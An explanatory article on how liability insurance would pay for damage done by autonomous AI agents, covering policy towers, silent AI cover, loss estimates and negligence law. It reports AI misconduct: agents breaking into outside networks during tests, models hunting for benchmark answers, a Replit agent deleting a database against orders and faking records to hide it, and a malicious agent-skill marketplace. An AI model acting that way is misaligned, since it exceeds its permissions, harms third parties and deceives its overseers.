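# Liability insurance for damage caused by autonomous AI systems

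## How does liability insurance pay for a large loss?

Liability insurance pays what a person or company legally owes to others for harm done to them, and usually the cost of fighting the claim. Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) buy this insurance as other companies do. Brokers quoted in *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in Hindustan Times, say the biggest AI developers hold the usual corporate policies, including general liability and cyber cover.

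Insurers drafted most liability policy wording without AI agents in mind. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, with little human direction, by using tools such as a browser, code or network access. In 2026 several agents entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission. Who would pay if one of them did serious damage there depends partly on the technology and the law, but much depends on how insurance handles any very large loss. There is a long record of how it does so, because power companies and others have already owed far more than their insurance covered.

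### Own losses and other people's losses

First-party insurance pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as a burnt warehouse and the income lost while the firm rebuilds it. Liability insurance is third-party insurance, which pays someone outside the contract between insurer and policyholder, and only if that person has a legal claim. Desjardins, a Canadian financial group that sells insurance, tells business customers that general liability cover can help with legal costs if someone sues, and with compensation if the business is liable, provided the policy covers the claim.

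One event can trigger both property and liability insurance. In November 2018 the Camp fire destroyed nearly 14,000 homes in and around Paradise, California, and the power company PG&E thought it probable that investigators would trace an ignition point to its equipment. Home insurers paid their own customers and then sued PG&E to recover the money, a step called subrogation. PG&E's *Wildfire-Related Contingencies*, a note to its 2018 accounts, counted 37 such complaints over that fire by late January 2019. By the end of 2019 PG&E put the claims from the Camp fire and earlier fires at $25.5 billion, of which $11 billion was for holders of subrogation claims. A home insurer's payment can therefore lead to a claim on someone else's liability insurance. An estimate of "insured losses" from a disaster may also include a great deal of money that no liability insurer will pay.

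### The main business policies

General liability insurance is the standard cover for injury to third parties and damage to their property. It is called public liability in Britain and Australia and commercial general liability (CGL) in the United States, but the policies are much the same. The American standard form dates from 1940, and *Colorado CGL Coverage A Demystified* (Colorado Lawyer, 2025) describes its three sections. Coverage A is for lawsuits over bodily injury and property damage, Coverage B insures a list of named legal wrongs called "personal and advertising injury", and Coverage C pays medical expenses for people hurt on the premises.

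Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions cover, pays for harm from mistakes in the services a firm performs for others. The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, includes errors in judgment, breaches of duty and negligent acts under that heading. Technology companies buy a version that covers faulty software and failed systems. Cyber insurance covers data breaches, break-ins to computer systems and online fraud. It commonly combines first-party cover for the firm's own costs with third-party cover for claims from outsiders. Directors' and officers' insurance protects the people who run a company against claims over how they ran it.

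Each policy has its own limit. Hawaiian Electric is the utility that many Maui residents blamed for the fire that razed Lahaina in August 2023. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hawaii Electric’s insurance is fraction of potential fire claims* reported the limits that the company gave state regulators. It had $165 million a year of general liability cover, $25 million of professional liability cover and $250 million of cover for damage to its own property from a named windstorm. A firm cannot ordinarily use one policy's limit to top up another's, so it matters which policy covers a claim. That usually depends on the legal nature of the claim and not on the technology behind it, according to *The End of ‘Silent AI’*, a guide for policyholders by the law firm Fenwick. A claim that an AI hiring tool discriminated against applicants would probably fall under employment practices insurance, while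 a claim that the same tool crashed and cost a client money would probably fall under errors and omissions cover.

### From the claim to the reinsurer

A liability claim starts when an injured outsider writes to the firm or sues it. The firm notifies its insurers, who check the claim against the policy, especially its exclusions, which are clauses that remove a kind of loss from the cover. Insurers often add exclusions as endorsements, which amend the standard form and override it where the two conflict.

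If the policy covers the claim, the firm pays the first part itself, up to an amount called the retention. The insurer pays the rest up to a limit, which may apply to each event or to all events in a year. A firm that uses up an annual limit in March has no cover left under that policy for a second disaster in October. Under many professional, cyber and directors' policies, defence lawyers' fees also count against the limit, so a long defence leaves less for the victims.

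Few insurers want to risk hundreds of millions of dollars on a single customer, so a large firm buys a tower, a stack of policies from several insurers in which each pays only after the layer below is used up. The primary insurer, at the bottom, sees nearly every claim that exceeds the retention. The insurers above it, who sell excess cover, may go for years without paying anything and then pay out their whole layer at once.

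Insurers buy reinsurance, which NAIC's *Reinsurance* (2024) describes as "insurance for insurance companies". In excess-of-loss reinsurance, a common form, the insurer pays claims up to a set amount and the reinsurer pays what is above it. Reinsurers can pass part of their own risk to other reinsurers, which is called retrocession. NAIC explains that a reinsurer owes money only once the insurer is liable under the original policy. An exclusion that releases the insurer therefore ordinarily releases the reinsurer too.

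### A $2 billion judgment

A hypothetical firm pays the first $10 million of any loss itself and has $300 million of insurance above that, split into three layers. A court orders the firm to pay $2 billion to the people it has harmed, and its insurers accept that the policies apply.

| Part of the judgment | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | The firm (retention) | $10 million |
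| $10 million to $60 million | Primary insurer | $50 million |
| $60 million to $160 million | Second insurer | $100 million |
| $160 million to $310 million | Third insurer | $150 million |
| Above $310 million | The firm | $1,690 million |

The insurers pay $300 million between them. The firm owes the other $1.7 billion, made up of its $10 million retention and everything above the top of the tower.

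Reinsurance helps make a tower possible, since it lets insurers offer larger layers than they could carry alone. Once a loss has happened, it affects how companies share the $300 million but not how much is available to the victims. Suppose the third insurer has excess-of-loss reinsurance for anything over $50 million. It then bears $50 million of its layer and its reinsurer bears $100 million, but the layer is still $150 million and the tower still ends at $310 million.

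Victims recover the remaining $1.7 billion only if the firm can pay it. If the firm can raise $500 million by selling everything it owns, they receive at most $800 million, leaving at least $1.2 billion unpaid. They receive less once banks and other creditors take their share of the $500 million. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof because it cannot pay the damages a court could award, and the prospect of paying them therefore deters it less.

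Insurance has covered an even smaller share of a real loss than the 15 per cent in this invented example. For the Camp fire alone, PG&E recorded $10.5 billion in claims by outsiders and $1.38 billion in insurance recoveries, or 13 per cent of the claims. The company then entered Chapter 11, the American procedure under which a business reorganises its debts in a bankruptcy court. This halted the pending lawsuits over the Camp fire, which by then had at least 4,200 plaintiffs, and PG&E expected the Chapter 11 process to determine what it would owe them.

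Hawaiian Electric had even less cover relative to its liability. Under a proposed settlement of the Maui claims, the utility and its parent company agreed to contribute $1.99 billion of a total of more than $4 billion. The utility's $165 million of general liability cover would pay about 8 per cent of that contribution, even if its insurers paid the entire limit.

These two cases show that a large company with lawyers, regulators and a well-understood hazard can be insured for only a small fraction of its worst loss. Both companies are utilities with power lines in dry country, so they are not a representative sample of business insurance, and most claims come nowhere near the top of a tower. A company with so little cover is not necessarily careless. Hawaiian Electric told its regulator that it left most of its own transmission and distribution network, worth roughly $9 billion, uninsured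 because cover was scarce and prohibitively expensive.

### Silent and affirmative cover

In the example, the insurers accepted that the policies applied. Insurers may not accept this when the cause of loss is new, and the policy wording may be unclear about whether it is covered.

The terms for this problem come from cyber insurance. In a supervisory statement, Britain's insurance regulator distinguished affirmative cyber risk, where a policy expressly covers cyber losses, from non-affirmative or "silent" cyber risk, where the policy neither includes nor excludes them (Prudential Regulation Authority, 2017). The regulator worried about insurers that had taken on losses they had never counted. It told insurers to reduce their unintended exposure, and suggested that they charge for the risk and cover it expressly, write a robust exclusion, or set a specific limit on the cover.

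AI now raises the same problem. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, define a silent-AI exposure as a loss that involves AI and falls under a policy whose wording did not clearly contemplate AI. They think such losses are harder to sort out than silent cyber losses, because AI may be the cause of the loss, the tool someone used to cause it, the product that failed, or only part of the background. For example, if an AI agent breaks into a supplier's network, one insurer may treat the loss as a cyber attack and another as a defective service, and each has a reason to prefer the interpretation that makes the other pay.

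Most AI cover today is silent in this way. The insurance broker Aon puts the share at more than 90 per cent of insured AI risks, according to Hindustan Times. This is one broker's figure, and the exact share is hard to measure, but it is plausible that most cover is silent. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise says that most business liability policies are assumed to cover AI activities.

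If a policy does not mention a risk, the policyholder may collect for a loss that the insurer never priced, or may learn only after the loss that the insurer interprets the contract differently. Affirmative cover names the risk, which removes some of that doubt, but it still has conditions and a limit.

### Why an agent's mistake can become a stranger's claim

A chatbot produces text, and a person usually decides what to do with it. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* describes a case in which Air Canada's customer service chatbot invented a discount. The airline had to honour the discount for the customer who complained, and no larger sum was at stake.

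Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites a report saying that AI agents carry out tasks themselves and can operate software, reach company data and move funds. The report is by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up with a commercial interest in AI insurance. If an agent works only on its own company's machines, a mistake is mainly a first-party loss, meaning a loss to the company itself. For example, if the agent wipes the company's database, the company can claim on its own first-party cover, if it has any, or write off the cost.

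An AI agent with access to outside networks can cause losses to third parties as well as to its developer's customers. Suppose a firm tells an agent to collect prices from suppliers' websites, and the agent finds a weak password, logs in to one supplier's ordering system and corrupts it. The supplier cannot take orders for a week. Unlike many paying customers, it never accepted terms of service that cap what the developer has to pay. Beyond any insurance of its own, the supplier can recover its loss only through a legal claim against the firm that deployed the agent or the company that built it, which is the kind of claim liability insurance is meant to pay. The agent may also repeat the mistake at every supplier on the list before a person checks what it is doing, so one error can produce many claimants.

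Whether insurance would pay them depends on three separate tests, and Hawaiian Electric's experience gives an example of each.

Whether liability insurance pays for a loss depends partly on whether the insured is liable. The utility denied wrongdoing and settled without admitting liability. If it had gone to trial and won, its liability insurers would have owed the people of Lahaina nothing, however much cover it had.

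*Does the policy respond?* Insurers say a policy "responds" when it applies to the claim. In February 2026 Hawaiian Electric sued four of its own property insurers over $80 million from the Maui fires, in a dispute about two policy forms (Romero, *Hawaiian Electric sues four insurers over $80 million Maui wildfire claim*). The dispute went to court even though it concerned first-party cover for fire, one of the risks insurers know best.

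*Is the limit large enough?* The utility's general liability limit was $165 million, and its share of the settlement was $1.99 billion.

Insurance pays a claim in full only if the insured firm is liable, the policy covers the loss, and the limit is large enough. If the firm is not liable, victims have only their own insurance or public aid. If the firm is liable but the policy does not cover the loss or the limit is too small, victims can still claim the unpaid amount from the firm, but they will recover only what it can pay.

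## What damage have AI agents done so far, and how large could it become?

AI agents entered the computer systems of several outside organisations in 2026, and public accounts of those intrusions describe little financial harm. Estimates of the damage agents could do in future run to hundreds of billions of dollars. These estimates are not based on a record of actual losses, so their reliability depends on the methods used, and some include losses that no liability insurer would cover.

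### The intrusions of 2026

The best-known case began in July 2026, when several OpenAI models gained access to the internet while the company was testing them on cybersecurity. They compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass a benchmark called ExploitGym. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

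The agents accessed third-party environments besides Hugging Face's, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Anthropic similarly disclosed at the end of July that its Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, some dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In one case, a model published a malicious software package that then ran on 15 systems. This harm is more concrete than looking through someone's files because the systems' owners had to find and remove the code, but the public reports don't include the cost of this work.

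Much less is known about the other two developers. Meta has said that its AI systems hacked into places they should not have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), which does not name the victims. The evidence about Google is even weaker. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life, mentions in passing that Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026. The article reports no damage or claim.

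The Australian case is the best documented, because ministers had to table the correspondence in parliament. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine for an internal test broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, took credentials or deleted data.

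Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". He also said that the agents' contacts with three other government websites appeared "entirely normal". The later timeline is a little less reassuring because it shows that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which runs one of those three sites.

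The Australian government still had to spend time and money responding to the breach. Services Australia's analysts worked overnight to confirm the weakness, the Australian Signals Directorate helped with a forensic investigation, and ministers set up a taskforce. The minister for government services also asked officials to move the portal's data to a better-protected platform. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* adds that the taskforce would consider whether anyone had committed a criminal offence. None of these accounts gives a cost for the work or mentions a claim against OpenAI.

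### What the victims and insurers have lost

On 27 August, before Australia had learned of the Medicare breach, Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* said the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta incidents "did not cause reported damage". But a commentary in the National Law Review the following month said AI systems had "caused real-world harm". It cited compromised infrastructure, exploited weaknesses in third parties' systems, and an AI system that cancelled a stranger's reservation to help a user jump a waiting list.

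The disagreement is mostly about what counts as damage. An organisation with an intruder in its network has to pay people to investigate and clean up, even if the intruder breaks nothing. But Reuters notes that the largest part of a cyber claim is usually business interruption, meaning income lost while systems are down. None of the published accounts of the 2026 intrusions describes a victim that had to stop trading.

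Two lawsuits have followed. A public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach on 29 September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). California sued on 16 November, accusing the company of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. The state says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

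California is seeking monetary damages, but NPR's report of the complaint gives no amount. The plaintiffs are California and an advocacy group, not Hugging Face, so the suits do not show what the breach cost Hugging Face. Such suits can still leave a developer with defence costs, which its liability insurers may have to pay, even if it has not caused a large loss.

Insurers have begun to see claims involving AI failures other than agents entering someone else's network. Allianz Commercial, which insures large companies, is tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros each, according to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026). Allianz thinks these cases could easily cost the insurance industry about $100 million in total. Its examples are shareholder lawsuits alleging that executives misled investors about AI, and accidents blamed on defective AI safety systems in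 vehicles.

The $100 million figure could be too low, because an insurer may record a loss as cyber crime or product liability without noting that AI was involved. Even so, Allianz says AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers based on its current claims data. The MIT AI Risk Initiative recorded 179 incidents in 2023 and 453 in 2025, but its count covers AI incidents in general and does not measure losses.

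People who use AI to commit crimes may already be costing insurers more than agents that exceed their instructions. Clients of Marsh, the insurance broker, reported 48 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of May and 105 in the last two weeks of October 2026, according to Reuters' *AI advances coincide with sharp rise in cyber incidents, Marsh data shows*. A Marsh executive attributed a significant number of the incidents to AI. Two fortnights are weak evidence of a trend, and a criminal using AI raises different legal questions from an agent that breaks into a system on its own. But the victim's losses could be similar in both cases, which is one reason past cyber attacks are useful for judging how much damage an agent could do.

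### Three ways to count a loss

Economic loss is everything that people and businesses lose, including missed sales. Insured loss is the part that insurers pay under first-party and liability policies combined. Legally recoverable loss, the only kind that concerns liability insurers, is what a court would order the responsible company to pay to others. The three can differ by a factor of ten or more for the same event, so figures can be meaningfully added or compared only if they measure the same kind of loss.

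No AI agent has caused a disaster, so the published figures below come from ordinary software failures, human attacks and hypothetical scenarios. They range from a loss at one company to harm that no payment could compensate for.

### One victim

An agent can seriously harm a single business by deleting its data. In April 2026, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, when it deleted a storage volume that held the company's live database (Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in which a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database after a user had told it to freeze all changes, then invented about 4,000 records to hide the loss.

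These were mainly first-party losses, although customers who depended on PocketOS's software could also have suffered losses. Neither account includes a cost figure.

Figures for individual victims of human attackers are better. The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million in 2024 when criminals impersonated its executives on video calls and persuaded an employee to transfer the money, according to Insurance Business. NotPetya, a computer worm that spread around the world in 2017, cost the drug maker Merck $870 million, FedEx $400 million and the shipping company Maersk $300 million, according to a 2018 Wired article by Andy Greenberg.

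An agent that disabled a large multinational's network could therefore expose its developer to a claim of several hundred million dollars from one victim. The 2026 intrusions caused far less damage, but several of them reached other organisations' systems, which is how such a loss would begin.

### Many customers of one model

Thousands of businesses use AI models from the same few suppliers. Trout and colleagues cite a figure of more than 80 per cent for the three largest suppliers' share of deployments, and point out that a defect in one supplier's models would reach all its customers at once. This makes the risk hard to insure, as a later section explains.

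Attackers have already exploited a shared agent platform on a small scale. Users of OpenClaw, a system for running AI agents, can download extra "skills" for their agents from a marketplace called ClawHub. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* reports that by February 2026 a review had found 341 malicious items on ClawHub, which had compromised more than 9,000 installations. The article gives no figure for the financial loss, which might be small if those installations had only modest access.

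The closest precedent for a costly failure of this kind is the faulty software update that the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers on 19 July 2024. No AI agent or attacker was involved. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines by Microsoft's count. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Delta Air Lines said it lost about $500 million, and sued CrowdStrike.

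Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and sells insurance against their failure, estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. This figure is a modelled economic loss, not a total of insurance claims, and it omits everyone outside the Fortune 500. Parametrix expected cyber insurance to pay only 10 to 20 per cent of it. CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, estimated insured losses worldwide at $400 million to $1.5 billion.

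CrowdStrike identified and withdrew the update within hours, but its customers had to repair many machines by hand. A fault in an AI model might take longer to find if agents did different kinds of damage at different customers. But a supplier that runs its model on its own servers can switch it off for everyone at once. CrowdStrike could not do this because its software had already crashed the machines it was on.

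### Widespread disruption

NotPetya shows what can happen when harmful code keeps spreading after its release. It appeared in June 2017, hidden in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, then spread to the networks of multinational companies and made computers unusable. Western governments later blamed the Russian military. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion, a figure that former homeland security adviser Tom Bossert confirmed to Greenberg. The assessment is not public, so the figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

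Property Claim Services, which compiles data on insured losses for the industry, estimated the insured losses from NotPetya at more than $3 billion. It attributed most of this to silent cover, where insurers faced claims for disabled computers under policies they thought covered only hazards such as fires and storms.

Estimates of losses larger than NotPetya's come only from hypothetical scenarios. The best known are from Lloyd's, the London insurance market. Its members sell cyber insurance, so they have some interest in people knowing how bad an attack could be, but also in being prepared for one themselves. For each scenario, Lloyd's and a partner described an attack, estimated which businesses would stop working and for how long, and calculated the financial loss.

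*Counting the Cost* (2017), by Lloyd's and the risk modelling firm Cyence, estimates the economic losses if attackers disabled a major cloud provider. In the most severe version of this scenario, the average loss is $53 billion, but losses could range from $15 billion to $121 billion, depending on which organisations the attack hit and how long the outage lasted.

*Business Blackout* (2015), by Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, estimates the losses that malicious software would cause if it damaged 50 generators and cut power to 93 million people in the north-eastern United States. The total is $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version of the scenario. These figures cover damage to equipment, sales lost by power companies and other businesses, and disruption to supply chains.

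| Event | Economic loss | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | More than $10 billion | More than $3 billion |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024, Fortune 500 only | $5.4 billion | $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion |
| Attack on a cloud provider, most severe version (scenario) | $53 billion | $8.1 billion |
| Blackout in the north-eastern United States (scenario) | $243 billion to over $1 trillion | $21 billion to $71 billion |

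In these four cases insurers pay between about 7 and 30 per cent of the economic loss, and the share is lowest in the largest scenario. Much of the rest is lost income that businesses never insured, and some falls within their retentions or above their policy limits.

In a still larger estimate from 2023, Lloyd's and the Cambridge centre put the cost of an attack on a major payments system at $3.5 trillion in lost world output over five years. This is the average of three versions of the attack, which ranged from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. The total includes losses such as those of a restaurant that loses customers in the resulting recession, but the restaurant would have great difficulty suing whoever caused the attack. The estimate is therefore no guide to what a liability insurer might owe.

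The same problem affects all the cyber figures to some degree. NotPetya's victims could not realistically collect damages from the Russian military. If an AI agent caused the same damage, the company behind it would have assets and perhaps insurance. The victims could sue that company, and so could their property insurers, as home insurers sued PG&E after the Camp fire. If the courts found the company liable, an AI disaster could cost liability insurers much more than a state-sponsored attack of the same size.

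These scenarios also concentrate on computer failures, while AI is used more widely. CyberCube's *AI Catastrophe Risk* argues that insurers need new frameworks for AI because it could affect several kinds of property and casualty insurance, not only cyber policies. That is a reason to treat the old cyber figures as incomplete, but it doesn't show that the total would be higher, because nobody knows how likely an agent is to start any of these events.

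### The $100 billion figure

The figure cited most often in discussions of AI catastrophe, $100 billion, comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report by Trout and colleagues. The AI insurance start-up AIUC led the report, whose co-authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, the insurer QBE and the broker Aon. According to the report, being listed as a co-author does not mean endorsing everything in it.

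In the report's summary, Trout and colleagues assume that an AI disaster has done about $100 billion of direct damage. They conclude that the American economy could then lose several trillion dollars of output over five years if insurers withdrew AI cover, businesses stopped adopting AI, regulators reacted strongly and investors pulled their money out. PYMNTS described the $100 billion as an estimate of the direct damage an AI catastrophe could cause, but in the summary it is an assumption.

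They point to the terrorism insurance market after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when insurers withdrew cover, freezing construction projects and grounding aircraft until governments stepped in. This precedent makes the wider slowdown believable, but it doesn't support the $100 billion figure, which the summary gives without a probability or a list of what the disaster would destroy. Insurance Business was right to call it a risk scenario rather than a forecast.

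AIUC did explain how it calculated another figure in the same report, which readers can easily confuse with the first. It estimated that a lack of good insurance could cost the United States about $200 billion of output over a decade by slowing the adoption of AI. AIUC started with an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise American output by up to 5.4 per cent over ten years. It then lowered the country's score for AI readiness in the IMF's approach and assumed that the gain would shrink in proportion. The $200 billion is therefore the value of growth that would not happen, for which nobody would have a legal claim.

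A digital disaster could plausibly cause $100 billion in damage. That figure is within the range that Lloyd's and Cyence gave for a severe attack on one cloud provider, and well below the figure for the blackout scenario. But it is not evidence of whether AI agents will cause such a disaster, and an insurer could not use it to set a premium.

Some people in the insurance industry think AIUC's warnings are overblown and serve to promote new products, according to PYMNTS. AIUC does have a commercial interest in the warnings. Exaggerating the risk may attract customers, but it may also frighten off the reinsurers whose money an insurer needs.

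Hindustan Times reports that, according to "insurers specializing in AI risks," the largest AI companies are running up potential legal liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. The article does not name the firm that made the calculation or explain the method. It quotes executives of AIUC and of Testudo, a British company that also sells AI insurance.

This claim is at least about the right kind of loss, but it covers much more than agents. The article discusses lawsuits that blame chatbots for suicides, lawsuits over copyrighted work in training data, and agents that hacked websites. Copyright holders could win billions even if no agent had ever left its test environment. The figure also describes potential liabilities, many of which courts may reject, so it is closer to the total people might sue for than to an expected loss.

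### Mass casualties

Trout and colleagues' category of "societal-scale risks" includes chemical, biological and nuclear harms, the collapse of critical infrastructure, and loss of control over AI. California's complaint against OpenAI also mentions possible attacks on power grids, hospital systems and emergency infrastructure. Any of these could kill many people, and the cost would depend heavily on the monetary value assigned to each death.

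Courts can award very large sums for a single accident. In 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driving software and awarded the victims more than $240 million, according to EconoFact. About $200 million of that was punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company rather than compensate the victims. Most juries award far less, so multiplying this award by the number of deaths in a disaster would overstate the likely liability.

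The US government's fund for victims of the September 11 attacks paid an average of about $2 million per death. The US Department of Transportation values a life at more than $13 million when it decides whether a safety measure is worth its cost, though no court is required to award that much. Economists derive such values from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of dying.

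At about $2 million per death, 10,000 deaths would amount to a loss of about $20 billion. At more than $13 million per death, the loss would be more than $130 billion. A real disaster with that many deaths would cost more, because neither total includes injuries, medical care or property damage. Both totals multiply a value per death by an assumed number of deaths, and they are not estimates of what an AI agent will do.

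The September 11 attacks are a useful check because insurers paid for them. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people and caused more than $40 billion in insured losses, according to Insurance Business. Dividing that sum by the number of deaths would be misleading, because a large part of it was for property damage and business interruption.

### Harm beyond compensation

A disaster far too small to endanger humanity can still leave a company unable to pay the damages it owes. If the disaster also bankrupted many insurers, people with valid policies might not be paid either.

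Some experts warn that AI systems with goals of their own could escape human control and, in the worst case, cause human extinction. Extinction does not belong in a table of losses, because no claimants, courts or insurers would remain. Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against it, but suggest that insuring smaller disasters with similar causes might still reduce the danger, if insurers made developers take precautions in return for cover.

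When Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public, it similarly warned prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It added that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The passages that CBS News quotes contain no dollar figure.

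Companies that sell shares have a strong incentive to list every danger they can think of, because investors find it harder to sue over a risk they were warned about. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common in filings for share sales. A warning that the product may endanger humanity is much less common. The warning means that a company with detailed knowledge of the technology was unwilling to tell investors that insurance would cover the worst outcomes, but it is not evidence of how likely the danger is.

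## Who is legally liable when an AI agent harms outsiders?

Liability insurance pays only what the insured legally owes. If an AI agent does great damage but the insured isn't liable for it, the insurer pays at most the lawyers' fees. Courts have decided very few cases about agents, so neither a developer nor its insurers can say how much each would have to pay after a serious accident. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that customers and users could bring claims over rogue agents but that the legal framework was uncertain, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026).

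An AI agent is not a legal person and has no money, so a victim has to find a person or company to sue. When a customer complained about a discount that Air Canada's chatbot had invented, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the idea. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it.

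### Negligence

An outsider would most likely sue for negligence. The outsider must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates.

American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Under this formula, a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a developer could have cut a test environment off from the internet for $100,000, and not doing so left a 1 per cent chance that an agent would escape and do $50 million of damage. The expected harm is $500,000, so skipping the precaution was careless. With a new technology nobody knows the probability, so a jury is more likely to ask what careful developers do.

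The harm must also have been foreseeable. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says in *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* (The Indian Express, reprinted from The New York Times) that this could be hard to prove if a model behaved harmfully for the first time, which could leave "victims without perpetrators". But courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so a plaintiff need not show that the developer could have predicted each step. After July 2026, a developer could hardly call it unforeseeable that an agent under test would break into another company's network. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that models could gain access to third-party systems, CBS News reported. A plaintiff's lawyer could quote that warning against the company.

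A case may also reach court long after the decisions it concerns. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes voluntary safety certificates for AI, described a jury examining what a developer did and didn't do ten years earlier (Hansen, in *AI on Trial*). Fathom wants such a certificate to count in the developer's favour at trial, so it has a reason to stress the problem. But the problem is real, and it also affects insurers, who may have to price a policy before anyone knows what standard of care a court will apply.

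Causation may be harder to prove than carelessness. In the earlier example of an agent that corrupted a supplier's ordering system, the supplier might learn from its logs only that someone logged in from a rented cloud server. The developer or deployer holds the record of what the agent did, and the supplier may need a court order to see it. The supplier would then have to prove that a reasonable safeguard would have stopped the agent. The defendant will blame the supplier's weak password, which in most American states would reduce the award but not defeat the claim.

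### Lost income without damaged property

A negligence claim can fail even when the defendant was clearly careless, because courts restrict recovery for pure economic loss, which is money lost without injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property.

A standard English example is *Spartan Steel* (1973). Contractors digging up a road cut the power cable to a steel factory. The factory recovered the value of the metal spoiled in its furnace and the lost profit on that metal, but nothing for the batches it could not melt while the power was off.

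The Supreme Court of California reached a similar conclusion in a 2019 case over the Aliso Canyon gas leak, which had driven thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles. Local businesses that lost customers sued the gas company, and the court held that they could not recover in negligence for purely economic losses. The decision matters a good deal for several of the largest AI developers, which have their headquarters in California.

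The supplier in the example can claim for the repair of its corrupted database, and probably for the lost week of orders, if a court treats the database as damaged property. Otherwise, it may recover little or nothing in negligence. The supplier's customers, who had to stop work because their parts never arrived, would probably recover nothing either way.

The rule on economic loss does not bar claims for physical harm. Anthropic's prospectus lists bodily injury, damage to expensive equipment and the release of hazardous substances among the things AI agents could cause, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. A person hurt in a chemical release would still have to prove negligence or a defective product.

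### When a criminal gives the instructions

If a criminal tells an agent to attack a hospital, the victim can sue the criminal, who is probably abroad, anonymous or penniless. If the victim sues the developer instead, the developer will argue that the crime broke the chain of causation between its own conduct and the harm. Courts often accept this argument, but not where the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A developer that knew its safeguards against the agent being used for hacking were easy to get round would have a weak defence.

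The defence is stronger for a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download and alter, because someone else may have removed the safeguards and the developer cannot monitor the model or switch it off. Legal experts quoted in the New York Times article say liability is less clear in such cases. Anthropic runs its models itself but still lists misuse by third parties as a source of liability that its insurance may not fully cover, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

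### Defective products and dangerous activities

Under strict liability, a defendant owes damages even if it took reasonable care. The most common form is product liability, which makes the seller of a defective product pay for injuries and property damage. Most American states let bystanders as well as buyers bring product liability claims, so someone with no connection to the developer could bring one.

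The victim must still prove a defect. For a design defect, many states require evidence of a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the harm. This is harder to show for an AI model than for a toaster with a missing fuse. An expert would have to show that different training or tighter permissions would have prevented the harm without making the agent useless, so the parties would repeat much of the argument over reasonable care.

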